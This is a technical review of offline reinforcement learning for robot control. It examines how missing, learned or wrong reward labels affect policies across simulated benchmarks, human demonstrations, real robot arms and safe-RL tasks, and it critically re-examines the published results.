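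Yu and colleagues also pooled data from four Meta-World tasks: opening and closing a door and a drawer. The average success rate was 33% without sharing, 56% with UDS and 71% with UDS plus CDS. They stress that about 60% of the borrowed data already succeeded at the target task, so labelling those data with zeros was wrong. But most of that figure comes from the two closing tasks, where 99% and 92% of the borrowed data count as successes because the door or drawer starts closed in recordings of the other tasks. UDS succeeded only 12% of the time at closing the door, compared with 48% for true rewards and 99% for a reward predictor. The labelled data alone were enough for 99% success at closing the drawer.

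Another test varied the share of successes in the borrowed data. UDS averaged 21% when 5% of the borrowed attempts were successes, worse than not sharing data at all, but 54% when half were and 57% when 90% were. The policies did better when more of the zeros were wrong, presumably because CQL stays near the recorded actions, and successful recordings contain better ones. Filtering may also have changed the amount of data.

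### Earlier robot data for which zero is correct

UDS resembles an earlier method in which the zeros are correct labels. In *COG*, Singh, Yu and colleagues (2020) wanted a robot to take an object out of a drawer. The recordings of this task all began with the drawer open, but a large set of earlier recordings showed the robot opening drawers and moving objects. The robot never completed the new task in the earlier recordings, so Singh and colleagues gave every step in them a reward of 0 and trained CQL on both sets.

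From the earlier data, the learner learns how to reach states from which it can do the new task. Suppose taking out the object earns a reward of 1 and takes 20 steps from an open drawer. With γ = 0.99, the open drawer is worth 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82. If the earlier recordings contain a 30-step way to open the drawer, Q-learning carries that value back through them, and the closed drawer is worth about 0.61. The two sets must overlap for this to work, because a state's exact value stays at 0 if no recorded path leads from it to success. In the hardest test, the robot had to pick up an obstruction, place it elsewhere, open the drawer and grasp the object, although no single recording showed the whole sequence.

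The learner uses the few labelled successes to identify which of many recorded behaviours to aim for. If every reward were zero, opening the drawer and closing it would receive the same reward, and Singh and colleagues used no terminals to separate the two.

### A deliberately low estimate

Hu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *The Provable Benefits of Unsupervised Data Sharing for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, return to estimating the missing rewards, but with pessimism about the estimates. Their method, provable data sharing (PDS), trains ten reward networks on the labelled data and gives each unlabelled step the reward

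r̂ = max(lowest of the ten estimates − kσ, 0),

where σ is the standard deviation of the ten. A very large k turns every estimate into 0, as in UDS. The method sets k from the average reward in the labelled data, m_L, and the average predicted reward in the unlabelled data, m_U:

k = 25 · max(m_L − m_U, 0) / |m_L|.

If m_L is 2 and m_U is 1.6, k is 5. A step with a lowest estimate of 1.5 and a σ of 0.1 then gets a reward of 1.0. If the unlabelled data look at least as good as the labelled data, k is 0 and the same step gets 1.5.

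For linear problems, Hu and colleagues prove that a theoretical version of the method loses at most

A/√(N₀C₀ + N₁C₁) + B/√(N₀C₀).

N₀ and N₁ are the numbers of labelled and unlabelled steps. C₀ and C₁ measure how well each set covers the optimal policy, and higher values mean better coverage. A and B depend on the size of the problem and the discount factor. With 10,000 labelled steps, 990,000 unlabelled steps and equal coverage, adding the unlabelled data shrinks the first term to a tenth of its size, because they reduce uncertainty about transitions. The second term doesn't change, because only labelled data reduce uncertainty about rewards.

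Hu and colleagues object to UDS because its average label error does not vanish as the labelled and unlabelled sets grow in proportion. They are right about the error, but a large label error does not necessarily reduce the learned policy's return, for instance when the labelled steps are a random sample of the data.

Their experiments used IQL as the learner. The table shows the four cases where the two sets differ most, with about 50,000 labelled and 100,000 unlabelled steps.

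| Robot | Labelled | Unlabelled | UDS | Plain prediction | PDS | True rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | Expert | Random | 53.3 | 27.9 | 42.7 | 18.1 |
| Hopper | Random | Expert | 4.3 | 84.7 | 92.3 | 40.1 |
| Walker2d | Expert | Random | 25.7 | 2.7 | 39.5 | 22.6 |
| Walker2d | Random | Expert | 0.4 | 95.3 | 101.4 | 15.8 |

Plain reward prediction did well when the unlabelled data were good, and filling in zeros did better when the data were bad. PDS did reasonably well in both cases, as expected from the rule for k.

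UDS's score of 4.3 on hopper seems to contradict the 95.9 that Yu and colleagues report when the labelled data is random and the unlabelled data is expert. The share of labelled data may explain the difference. Yu and colleagues got 95.9 when labelled random steps made up 1% of the data, 81.8 when they made up 9%, and 10.0 when they made up half. Here they made up a third. The learner also differs, so this explanation isn't certain.

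Surprisingly, training on the true rewards scored lower than PDS on nine of the ten hopper and walker2d mixtures and tied on the tenth, so a high score doesn't by itself show that the estimated rewards were accurate. Training on zeros throughout would show how much the estimates contribute, but the comparisons don't include such a run. The paper also gives two different scores for PDS on one walker2d mixture, 39.5 in the main table and 77.6 in an appendix.

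### Rewards learned from pairs of clips

PDS needs a numerical reward for every labelled step, which people find hard to provide. They can more easily watch two short clips and pick the better one. Shin and colleagues take these clips from the fixed dataset, so the robot doesn't have to perform anything new.

A network assigns a reward to each state, and R̂ is the sum of these rewards over a clip. The *Bradley–Terry model* turns the sums into a probability that a person prefers clip B to clip A:

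P(B over A) = exp R̂(B) / (exp R̂(A) + exp R̂(B)).

If R̂ is 2 for B and 1 for A, the probability that B is preferred is 0.73. Training adjusts the network to maximize the probability of the answers it has received. If the clips have equal lengths, adding a constant to every reward leaves all these probabilities unchanged, so the answers can't determine the offset, even though the offset matters when episodes can end.

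To learn more from each answer, Shin and colleagues train several networks from different random starting points and look for pairs of clips that the networks rank differently. If a share p of the networks scores clip A higher, the disagreement is p(1 − p). With seven networks, a 4–3 split gives 0.24 and full agreement gives 0. The researchers request a preference label for the pair with the highest disagreement, retrain the networks and repeat. Finally, they label the whole dataset with the learned reward and run AWR, an ordinary offline learner.

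For the U-shaped maze in Maze2D, they started with five random pairs and added ten chosen ones. A program answered the questions using the true reward, so there were no mistakes. The learned reward then labelled a million steps, and the resulting policy scored 93.5 on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and AWR with true rewards scores 100. (The text gives 15 comparisons, but a table caption implies only 10.)

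The table compares this with randomly chosen pairs. The last column puts the audit's results on the same scale and shows the better of two trivial rewards, zero and the dataset's average.

| Dataset | Pairs chosen by disagreement | Random pairs | Better constant reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze2D, U-shaped maze | 93.5 | 78.2 | 13 |
| Maze2D, medium maze | 86.4 | 71.6 | −11 |
| halfcheetah-random | 113.7 | 96.1 | 80 |
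| hopper-medium | 93.6 | 90.4 | 104 |
| hopper-medium-replay | 98.4 | 97.8 | 108 |

In the mazes, rewards learned from a few comparisons recovered most of the performance that a million true rewards provide, and no constant reward came close, but a constant beat the learned reward in the two hopper rows. Without the table's last column, the 98.4 on hopper-medium-replay would look like the best result for preference learning apart from halfcheetah.

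The benefit of choosing pairs by disagreement is less certain. Each score is an average of three runs. With a statistic that gives less weight to the best and worst runs, the lead over random pairs shrinks to 96.2 against 89.5 in the U-shaped maze and 91.4 against 90.6 in the medium one. On a traffic dataset, random pairs did better, scoring 110.1 against 89.0.

Shin and colleagues also trained policies to behave differently using the same recordings, which is impossible with a constant reward. They recorded 200-step episodes of a cart moving randomly with a pole attached. On average, the pole spun clockwise for 71 steps and anticlockwise for 72. A policy trained on preferences for clockwise spinning spun the pole that way for 128 steps, and one trained on preferences for anticlockwise spinning did so for 190. A third policy balanced the pole for 111 steps, compared with 23 in the recordings.

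In a study with six people, each person answered 100 randomly chosen comparisons, and the method then picked the informative ones. This took much more labeling effort than the simulated test. With these answers, the method reached a return of 122.6 in the medium maze, compared with 134.6 for true rewards.

### Correcting a bad reward with one expert run

Sometimes every step has a label but the developer doesn't trust the labels. Li, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Mind the Gap*, repair them with a small amount of expert data. Their method, reward gap minimisation (RGM), adds a learned correction Δr to the recorded label r̂ and solves two problems together. The inner one finds a policy for the corrected reward that stays near the data:

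maximise E_d[ r̂ + Δr ] − α · D(d, d_data),

where d is the share of time the policy spends on each state and action, d_data is the same for the dataset, and D measures the difference between them. The outer problem adjusts Δr so that the resulting d comes as close as possible to the expert's.

RGM compares the expert's behaviour with the dataset by training a classifier to distinguish expert steps from ordinary ones. If the classifier gives a step a 0.2 probability of being ordinary, and so a 0.8 probability of being expert, that step is 0.8/0.2 = 4 times as common in the expert's behaviour as in the dataset. RGM trains the policy by weighted imitation of the recorded actions.

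Li, Hu and colleagues tested RGM on 12 D4RL datasets for hopper, halfcheetah and walker2d, with a single expert trajectory for each. They flipped the sign of either half or all of the rewards. The table gives average normalised scores. BC averaged 39.5.

| Learner | True rewards | Half flipped | All flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| RGM | 54.1 | 52.0 | 41.9 |
| IQL | 59.8 | 32.0 | 14.0 |
| TD3+BC | 58.2 | 24.6 | 7.7 |
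| CQL | 60.5 | 35.5 | −0.3 |

One expert run made RGM far less sensitive to wrong rewards, though RGM performed slightly worse when the rewards were right. But when all reward signs were flipped, RGM was only slightly better than BC on average, and on walker2d-medium it scored 38.4, while BC scored 75.3.

Flipping the sign of the reward on a random half of the steps makes the average label 0.5r − 0.5r = 0, so a learner that averages labels can learn nothing from them. RGM's correction can do better because it takes the recorded label as an input. In hopper, most true rewards are positive, so a negative label is strong evidence of a flip.

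The standard learners did much worse here than in the earlier experiments on the survival instinct. On hopper-medium with the sign of every reward flipped, CQL scored 11.2, compared with 89.0 in the earlier study, and IQL scored 35.5, compared with 63.0. In that study, Li, Misra and colleagues deleted the falls from the data and used the true score to choose each learner's settings. Either of these choices could explain the difference.

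The table also favours RGM, because the other three learners were trained without the expert run. Two imitation methods designed to use expert data, DWBC and SMODICE, averaged 22.6 and 33.2, below plain BC. The comparison doesn't include RGM trained with every recorded reward set to zero, which would show how much of its score comes from the expert run alone.

Recorded rewards can add useful information even when some of them are wrong. In an 8 × 8 grid, the labels wrongly punished some steps on the expert's path but correctly punished stepping into fire. The corrected reward removed the false punishments and kept the agent away from the fire.

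On AntMaze, RGM scored 13.7 and 3.3 on two datasets where IQL, CQL and TD3+BC all scored 0. Those three learners trained on rewards of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. The papers that introduced IQL and CQL subtract 1 from every reward on these tasks, and doing the same here might have closed much of the gap without expert data.

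## Comparisons on human demonstrations and reports from working robots

Programs generated most of the data in the experiments so far. On human demonstrations, offline RL has often done worse than plain imitation, even when every reward label was correct. The best-known evidence is the 2021 study by Mandlekar and colleagues, whose datasets and code are called robomimic.

They compared six learners on simulated robot arms. BC and BC-RNN only imitate, and BC-RNN does so with a recurrent network, which carries a memory of earlier steps. Hierarchical behaviour cloning (HBC) proposes a short-term goal and then imitates the way people reached such goals. IRIS does the same but chooses the goal with a learned value function. The other two are CQL and BCQ. BCQ proposes actions similar to the recorded ones and takes the one with the highest Q-value. The reward label was always 1 for completing the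 task and 0 otherwise.

They also had machine-generated data for two tasks, lifting a cube and moving a can into a bin. An online RL program learned each task, and at regular points in its training they recorded 300 attempts, so the data mix skilled and clumsy behaviour. The program could not learn the harder tasks, such as fitting a square nut over a rod or passing a hammer between two arms. The table gives success rates in percent.

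| Task and source of data | BC | BC-RNN | BCQ | CQL | HBC | IRIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube, machine | 65.3 | 70.7 | 91.3 | 64.0 | 47.3 | 96.0 |
| Can, machine | 64.7 | 68.7 | 75.3 | 1.3 | 40.7 | 48.0 |
| Can, one operator | 95.3 | 100 | 88.7 | 38.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Can, six operators | 86.0 | 100 | 62.7 | 22.0 | 91.3 | 92.7 |
| Square nut, one operator | 78.7 | 84.0 | 50.0 | 5.3 | 82.6 | 78.7 |
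| Square nut, six operators | 52.7 | 78.0 | 14.0 | 0.7 | 60.7 | 52.7 |
| Two arms, one operator | 17.3 | 71.3 | 7.3 | 0.0 | 48.6 | 41.3 |

The can task allows the clearest comparison because only the source of the data changes. BCQ beat BC by about 11 points on machine-generated data but trailed it by 7 points on data from one human operator and by 23 on data from six. On the square nut task, it trailed by 29 points with one operator and 39 with six. CQL's low scores are weaker evidence about the effect of human data, since it also scored 1.3 on the machine-generated can data.

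### Paired successes and failures

All the learners had correct labels, but most of the human datasets contained few differences for the labels to mark. Mandlekar and colleagues therefore made a dataset in which the label should help as much as possible. For each of 100 starting positions, one operator recorded a success, with the can in the correct bin, and a deliberate failure, with the can tossed outside it. Half the recordings show the wrong behaviour, so staying within the data does not by itself favour success.

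BCQ succeeded 44.7% of the time, compared with 64.0% for BC, which does not use the reward labels. CQL succeeded 6.0% of the time, BC-RNN 70.0%, HBC 70.7% and IRIS 75.3%.

BC's 64.0 is probably an overestimate. The study tested each policy 40 times during training, with 50 attempts per test, and reported the best result. If the tests were independent, a policy that succeeded half the time would score about 65% this way. BC's score is therefore about what a policy would get if it picked the good or the bad recording at random. By the same calculation, BCQ's real success rate was about 30%, so it did worse than BC, which ignores the reward.

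The labels contained enough information to do better. In another test, BC-RNN reached at least 75% on the cube and can tasks with 40 demonstrations from one operator, a fifth of the usual data. A policy cloned from the 100 labelled successes, with the 100 failures deleted, would probably have matched or beaten every learner in the comparison.

### Memory, coverage and sparse rewards

People act partly from memory, and memory clearly helps an imitator, since BC-RNN beat BC by 54 points on the two-arm task. But memory can't fully explain why BCQ lost to BC, because neither has any. HBC and IRIS are a better comparison because both have memory and they differ mainly in IRIS's value function. Adding the value function doubled the score on the machine-generated cube data, from 47.3 to 96.0, but lowered it on the square nut, from 82.6 to 78.7 with one operator and from 60.7 to 52.7 with six. Each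 score averages only three runs, so the smaller drop could be chance.

Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, suggest other ways human data might differ from ordinary simulated data. They wrote scripts that produce human-like demonstrations, with smooth motions, varied strategies and occasional mistakes, but very little random jitter around each path. On two tasks, a cloned policy that chose one action at a time failed almost completely, even with an endless supply of fresh demonstrations. A policy that committed to 25 actions at once did far better. They cite earlier work in which giving the policy a history didn't reliably solve the problem either. BCQ and CQL normally choose one action at a time, which may have hurt them, although plain BC had the same handicap.

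Narrow data also make Q-values harder to learn. The machine-generated recordings show many ways of handling similar situations, some good and some bad, so a learner can compare them. Human demonstrations stay close to a few successful paths. *Freeze, Don't Clone* (2026) notes that all 300 recordings in each six-operator dataset it used are successes, so the labels distinguish them only by length. With γ = 0.99, the discounted value at the start is 0.37 for a success after 100 steps and 0.22 for one after 150. The difference in value between two neighbouring actions is usually much smaller than this gap, and the network's errors can easily exceed it.

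The sparse reward alone is a poor explanation, because BCQ did well on machine data with the same kind of label. Narrow coverage fits the results better, but it doesn't fully explain why BCQ also did badly on the paired dataset, which includes failures. Perhaps 200 recordings were too few to learn reliable Q-values, or BCQ needed different settings.

### When offline RL should beat imitation

Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, respond to this mixed evidence with theory and new experiments. Let C be the coverage ratio from single-policy concentrability, which is 1 if the data come from the optimal policy itself. Let H be 1/(1 − γ), S the number of states and N the number of recorded steps. If no return can exceed 1, as in tasks that end in success or failure, the loss of BC is at most about

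(C − 1) · H/2 + S · H/N,

and the loss of a pessimistic learner is at most about

√(C · S · H/N) + C · S · H/N,

leaving out constants and logarithms.

With perfect demonstrations, C is 1 and BC has the better bound. If S · H/N is 0.01, BC's bound is 0.01 and the pessimistic learner's is 0.11. They also prove that no learner can improve on BC's rate in the worst case. But if the demonstrations are slightly flawed, with C = 1.01 and γ = 0.99, the first term of BC's bound is already 0.5, and collecting more demonstrations doesn't reduce it. Both terms of the pessimistic learner's bound shrink as N grows.

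Tasks with few *critical states*, where only a few actions are good, favour offline RL. For example, a robot arm can approach a cup in many ways but has to close its gripper precisely. During the approach, rewards can help a learner find good-enough actions, while BC copies the demonstrator's exact mixture of actions. Data with some mistakes also favour offline RL, because a learner can learn from them where mistakes lead and how to recover. In long tasks, a pessimistic learner with such data can have a better bound than BC with the same amount of expert data.

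Their experiments compare BC with CQL, before and after tuning. The tuning requires no trials on the task and is based on how the learned Q-values behave during training. For example, if they become extremely negative, it randomly switches off parts of the network to reduce overfitting. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over three runs.

| Task | Demonstrator | BC | CQL, untuned | CQL, tuned |
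|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hammer | Person | 71.0 | 62.5 | 78.1 |
| Door | Person | 86.3 | 70.3 | 79.1 |
| Pen | Person | 73.0 | 64.0 | 74.1 |
| Open drawer, grasp | Script | 33.2 | 22.8 | 51.9 |
| Close, open, grasp | Script | 17.4 | 20.0 | 49.7 |
| Pick, place, open, grasp | Script | 14.5 | 12.3 | 23.5 |

Tuning clearly matters, since CQL lost to BC on five of these six tasks before tuning and won on five after it. On the human data, however, tuned CQL was only about as good as BC, with differences of 7 points or less either way and uncertainties of 5 to 9 points. On a fourth human task, moving a ball to a target, every learner scored zero. The comparison favored BC, because its score is for the best checkpoint found during training.

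The largest gains came from changing the data. When CQL trained on scripted data that included failed attempts, it succeeded 92.4%, 90.3% and 85.7% of the time on the three scripted tasks, in the table's order. BC trained on the same amount of expert data succeeded at most 33.2% of the time. This is evidence that limited coverage is a major reason for the poor results on human demonstrations.

Mandlekar and colleagues also tried other settings for BCQ and CQL, but both still learned poorly from human demonstrations. They chose the best checkpoint by testing policies in the simulator, which is impractical on a real robot. When they used the final checkpoint, or the one with the lowest error on held-out demonstrations, the success rate fell by a relative 10% to 100%.

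### Offline learners on a real arm

Zhou, Ke and colleagues (2022), in *Real World Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realistic Data Source*, tested offline learners on a physical arm with about 3,000 recordings. Scripts rather than people produced the data, but the scripts mostly succeeded and scored about as well as a human operator. The learners were BC, IQL, MOReL, and AWAC, a relative of AWR that weights actions by learned Q-values. Each policy had 12 trials, each scored by the highest reward it reached, which is about 1 for a perfect result on most tasks.

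| Task | Average score in the data | BC | Best offline RL learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 0.960 | 0.924 | 0.925 (AWAC) |
| Slide a lid | 0.819 | 0.681 | 0.767 (IQL) |
| Lift the lid | 0.948 | 0.823 | 0.880 (IQL) |
| Pick up and place the lid | 0.875 | 0.818 | 0.750 (MOReL) |

Implicit Q-learning (IQL) beat behavioral cloning (BC) on two tasks, lost to it on the hardest and tied with it on the easiest. No learner matched the average score of its training data. The scores are for the best of four ways of representing states and actions. IQL scored 0.880 on lifting with one representation but made the arm crash with another.

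Rewards mattered more when the data came from other tasks. Zhou and colleagues took recordings of sliding and lifting, recomputed their rewards for picking and placing, and trained on these alone. IQL scored 0.842 and BC 0.605. The recordings showed useful movements but no complete solution, so imitation was of limited use. Surprisingly, IQL scored only 0.601 with recordings of picking and placing itself, apparently because it learned to grasp better from the sliding data. Data from another task could also hurt, as when IQL trained on sliding data and scored only 0.258 on lifting.

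### Recent work with the robomimic data

Of the recent papers that use robomimic, the two closest don't repeat the offline comparison with newer learners. *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data* (2026) retrained BC-RNN and came within 6 percentage points of the published success rates on the square nut and 7 on the can. That makes the imitation results more trustworthy, but doesn't test whether a newer value-based method could beat them. *Freeze, Don't Clone* does use newer learners on the six-operator data for the cube and can, but it studies what happens when they then practise online. A gain after practice could come from the new attempts, so it wouldn't show whether the learner can use the fixed demonstrations well.

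Developers of working robots often start with imitation, let the robot try the task, and retrain on a dataset that includes its failures. Each round of training is offline, but the outcomes in the data vary much more than in a set of polished demonstrations.

### π*0.6: turning outcomes into an instruction

The company Physical Intelligence used this approach for *π*0.6*, a *vision-language-action model* (VLA), which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs motor commands. A person first marks each attempt as a success or failure. That label and the penalty of 1 per step described earlier determine the return at each step, which in a successful attempt is minus the number of steps left. A second network learns to predict that return from the images and the instruction.

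The next step is to compare the prediction before and after a stretch of N steps:

advantage = (sum of the next N rewards) + V(later) − V(now).

Suppose the network predicts 100 more steps, and 50 steps later it predicts 30 more. The advantage is −50 − 30 + 100 = 20, so the robot is 20 steps ahead of schedule. If the robot instead drops something and the later prediction is 110, the advantage is −60. Each action whose advantage exceeds a threshold gets the text "Advantage: positive" as an extra input, and the rest get "Advantage: negative". The policy learns to imitate all the actions, and at run time it receives the positive text. This resembles a decision transformer, but the policy is given a yes-or-no judgement of each action instead of a requested return.

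Human corrections always count as positive, and so do the demonstrations the company uses to first adapt the model to a task. Training on this data doesn't depend on the outcome labels, which should limit the damage if those labels are wrong.

The tasks were folding laundry, making espresso and assembling cardboard boxes. For T-shirts and shorts, the company collected 300 attempts in each of two rounds, with no human corrections. For boxes, it collected 600 unaided attempts and 360 with corrections in each round. The main measure was throughput, the number of successful completions per hour.

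- On espresso and a harder laundry task, the on-robot data more than doubled throughput and roughly halved the failure rate.
- On T-shirts and shorts, throughput rose by 50% over the two rounds.
- On boxes, it fell after the first round, then reached about twice its starting level after the second.
- The final success rate was above 90% on every task except the harder laundry.

In a separate test, the starting policy often folded a shirt with its collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, with no corrections, the policy succeeded 97% of the time.

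These gains are large enough to be useful, but they reflect several changes at once. The final policy had more data than the starting policy and, on some tasks, human corrections. A more controlled comparison used the same T-shirt data to train policies with AWR and with PPO, a standard online method. Both did much worse, and AWR produced slow policies. The methods in that comparison differed in how the policy uses the value estimates, but the outcome labels were the same.

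The labels may matter less than they seem to. Most failures in box assembly happened because the robot ran out of time. If someone marked every attempt as a success, the penalty for each step would still make these long attempts look worse than quick ones. But when a garment is folded with its collar facing the wrong way, only the outcome label identifies the failure, because a bad fold can be as quick as a good one. People also judged the final policies, so a mistake they made consistently could affect both the training data and the reported success rate.

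### Q-Planning: a frozen imitator with a value function

*Beyond Imitation* (Giridhar, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) leaves the imitation policy unchanged and trains only a Q-function. Its method, Q-Planning, draws 32 or 64 candidate sequences of about 30 actions from the policy, scores each with the Q-function, and executes their weighted average, with weights proportional to exp(Q/λ). The Q-function first learns from the same successful demonstrations as the policy, then also from the robot's own successes and failures. A failed attempt receives a reward of 0 at every step, and no future value is added after its last step.

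This is close to the idea behind BCQ, since the Q-function only chooses among actions that are likely under the imitation policy. In a simulated test, Giridhar and colleagues also used it to score candidates made by adding random noise to the policy's output. The success rate was 89.5% with these candidates, 90.0% with the policy alone, and 93.0% with candidates drawn from the policy. They attribute the difference to the Q-function overestimating the value of jerky movements outside the training data.

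On a real two-armed robot, they started with 100 demonstrations of each of two tasks and collected 20 attempts per task in each of five rounds. A person judged every attempt, but nobody took over the controls.

| Task | Imitation policy | With Q-function from demonstrations | After five rounds | Imitation of new successes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack cups | 40% | 65% | 90% | 55% |
| Put a card in a wallet | 25% | 40% | 80% | 30% |

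With 20 trials, a success rate of 90% has a 95% confidence interval of about 70% to 97%, and a rate of 40% has one of about 22% to 61%. The overall gains are therefore unlikely to be chance, but the smaller steps could be. Giridhar and colleagues credit the gains to learning from failures, which a method that only imitates successes discards. This is plausible, but the two methods also differ in what they train. Training Q-Planning on only the new successes would isolate the effect of the failures.

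The settings also limit how strongly the labels can affect the robot. Q-values lie between 0 and 1 and λ is 1, so the best candidate can have at most e, or about 2.7, times the weight of the worst. A difference of 0.1 in Q changes a weight by only 11%. The executed action is therefore never very far from a plain average of the candidates, and even reversed labels could shift it only to a limited extent. Averaging alone might account for some of the first improvement, from 40% to 65% and from 25% to 40%. Running the robot with equal weights would test this. The later improvement must have another source, since the policy didn't change and only the Q-function kept learning.

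### GR-BC: counting the steps to a recorded success

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-Reweighted Behavior Cloning with Human Interventions for Precise Robotic Manipulation*, do without a learned reward or value function. Their method, GR-BC, links the recordings into a graph and uses it to decide which actions to imitate. It works in four steps:

1. It takes every fifteenth frame as a point and connects consecutive points in a recording.
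2. It connects points in different recordings if they look alike from all three cameras and the gripper is open in both or closed in both.
3. It finds the shortest route from each point to the end of any successful recording, and converts the length into a progress score between 0 and 1.
4. It checks whether each sequence of 30 actions raised the score. Sequences that made no real progress, or slipped back too far on the way, get a weight of 0. The others get a weight between 1 and 1.5.

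When a robot loses its grip and recovers, the training data can therefore include the recovery without the mistake. The method also uses the useful parts of failed attempts, because links between recordings connect them to successful attempts. On one assembly task, 98.3% of the points in failed attempts had a route to success through these links, and the method gave no weight to about a quarter of all sequences.

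The four tasks were fitting a model part into a socket, inserting a graphics card, tightening two screws and inserting a memory stick. Each began with 100 to 215 demonstrations. The robot then added 185 to 390 attempts per task over several rounds, and a person could take over at any moment. GR-BC succeeded 91% of the time and outperformed AWR, a version with a learned reward model, and a baseline that imitates everything equally.

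For the graphics card, GR-BC did much better than equal weighting with three VLAs. Over three rounds, success rates rose from 3% or less to 92% with GR-BC and 63% with equal weighting for X-VLA, 93% and 55% for π0.5, and 35% and 14% for SmolVLA. Li, Yang and colleagues give no trial counts for these percentages, so small differences, such as 10% against 8% after SmolVLA's first round, are hard to interpret.

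The only reward information in GR-BC is whether each recording succeeded, and errors in the two directions would have very different effects. Marking a success as a failure would remove one of the graph's many end points, but marking a failed insertion as a success would make that failure a goal. Every similar failure would then appear close to completion, and the method would imitate the actions that led there. Taking the shortest route makes this worse, because one false success is enough to create a shortcut, however many correct recordings there are.

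Their tests of the progress score don't show how serious this is. The score separated all 30 successes from all 30 failures on each task, but the graph already contained the outcomes of those attempts. In a fairer test on the screw task, they built the graph from demonstrations alone and scored 35 new attempts. The score correctly identified all 17 failures but classified 2 of the 18 successes as failures. Both tests used correct outcome labels.

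### Usefulness and robustness in robot reports

Experiments on working robots rarely change only the labels. The gains of π*0.6, Q-Planning and GR-BC show that outcome labels can be useful, but not how well these systems would cope with wrong ones. A policy that improves a great deal with correct labels could still fail completely with faulty ones. The improvement could also come mostly from extra practice and human corrections.

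Comparisons with equal weights come closer to isolating the effect of the labels, because AWR weights all data equally when every label is zero. *TOPReward* reports one such test on six real tasks, with 50 demonstrations and 10 trials each. Weighting the demonstrations by a vision-language model's estimates of progress beat ordinary cloning of the same data on all six tasks. Scores were based on the share of subtasks completed, so a robot could score well without finishing a task. The result is evidence that the progress estimates were informative, but the test included no deliberately wrong estimates.

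*Grana* (2026) compares policies trained with different reward models on two model-building tasks, keeping the recordings, the starting policy and the weighting rule the same. This is the right design for studying labels, but it has only 12 trials per task. If a policy succeeds in 6 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from about 25% to 75%, so only a very large difference between reward models would be clear. Both reward models were also trained on 100 labelled recordings of each task, so neither represents a badly faulty reward model.

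A direct test would require the least retraining with Q-Planning, because the large imitation policy stays fixed. Developers could copy the stored attempts, set all their outcomes to zero or flip a known share of them, and retrain only the Q-function. They could then measure the effect of the labels by comparing the resulting policies from the same starting positions. They would need more than 20 trials per policy, though. If the true success rate were 90% with correct labels and 70% with wrong ones, they would need about 60 trials of each policy for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

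## Whether robustness to wrong rewards makes a learner safe or hard to correct

If the recorded data determine most of what a policy does, wrong reward labels can do only limited harm, but correcting the labels may also do little to change the policy. Li and colleagues tested the first consequence by training on data from which they had removed unsafe behaviour. They warn about the second but did not test it.

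### Ordinary learners on safety tasks

Datasets for safe offline RL usually label every step with a cost as well as a reward, and the learner must maximize reward while keeping the total cost below a limit. If a pessimistic learner stays inside the data and the data contain only safe states, it shouldn't need the cost labels. Li and colleagues tested this corollary of their theorem on 16 datasets from SafetyGymnasium, in which two simulated robots, a simple one called *point* and a car, each do four tasks at two levels of difficulty. They deleted every step with a non-zero cost and trained unmodified versions of ATAC and PSPI on the rest.

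The table gives the average cost per episode as a multiple of the limit, so a policy counts as safe if its number is at most 1. Each cell has one number per difficulty level. The last column shows the best specialised method for each task, trained on the full data with cost labels.

| Robot and task | ATAC | PSPI | Best specialised method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point, button | 0.82, 0.89 | 1.04, 1.29 | 1.35, 1.51 |
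| Point, circle | 2.79, 4.45 | 2.39, 2.84 | 0.69, 1.05 |
| Point, goal | 0.94, 2.30 | 0.90, 2.55 | 0.98, 1.31 |
| Point, push | 0.51, 0.68 | 0.85, 0.81 | 0.86, 0.99 |
| Car, button | 1.25, 1.22 | 1.11, 1.04 | 1.60, 1.58 |
| Car, circle | 5.51, 5.96 | 5.92, 5.99 | 1.73, 2.53 |
| Car, goal | 0.99, 1.00 | 0.78, 1.05 | 0.78, 0.91 |
| Car, push | 0.96, 0.95 | 0.75, 0.81 | 0.40, 1.07 |

ATAC stayed within the limit on 9 tasks, PSPI on 6 and the best specialised method on 7. That is a good result for learners without cost labels, but ATAC earned less reward than the specialised method on all five point tasks where it was safe. On the four car tasks where it was safe, the two earned about equal rewards.

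On the four circle tasks, ATAC and PSPI exceeded the cost limit by a factor of 2.4 to 6. Li and colleagues suspect that these datasets are hard to learn from, because other methods struggle with them too. But the best specialised method there, a decision transformer that takes the cost limit as an input, had less than half the cost of either learner on all four tasks.

The experiment also used the correct reward labels in every run, so it shows that ordinary learners can sometimes manage without cost labels, but not that they stay safe when the reward is wrong. It doesn't isolate the effect of pessimism either, because it leaves out BC, which might have been just as safe if trained on the same filtered data.

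Li and colleagues chose the settings using the true reward and cost in the simulator. For each task they tried four values of β with three runs each, then kept the safe policy with the highest reward, or the one with the lowest cost if none was safe. Unlike in their D4RL experiments, they did no fresh runs afterwards. The published results for the specialised methods were selected in the same kind of way, and also had the advantage of a choice between methods.

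A bigger problem is that the experiment's cost limit is much looser than the corollary's guarantee. Under the corollary, the policy visits only safe states with high probability, whereas the experiment allows a total cost of 34.29 per episode. (The published scores average over limits of 20, 40 and 80, which is equivalent to a single limit of 34.29.) Even ATAC's best result, 0.51 of that limit, is a cost of about 17 per episode, after training on data with no costs at all. Every policy in the experiment sometimes entered unsafe states.

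### What deleting unsafe steps does to the data

Suppose a delivery robot's recordings cross a patch of wet floor, and each step on it has a cost of 1. Deleting those steps cuts each recording into two pieces, one ending at the edge of the patch and the other beginning on the far side, with no recorded action leading from one to the other. An exact pessimistic learner can then assume the worst about the crossing. In the ATAC and PSPI code, it can assign the crossing a value as low as −200 when γ = 0.99, so it would avoid the patch.

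A neural network may not assign such a low value, because it gives similar outputs for similar inputs. If the dry floor on both sides is worth 50 and the patch is narrow, the network will probably value the patch at around 50 too. Lowering that value sharply would also distort the values of the dry floor, where the network has data to fit. The proofs avoid this problem by assuming a separate value for every state and action. In practice, the way a network generalises determines where the data "end".

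Even if the critic values the patch correctly, the policy network can output a slightly wrong steering command that takes the robot onto it. The theory leaves out such training errors.

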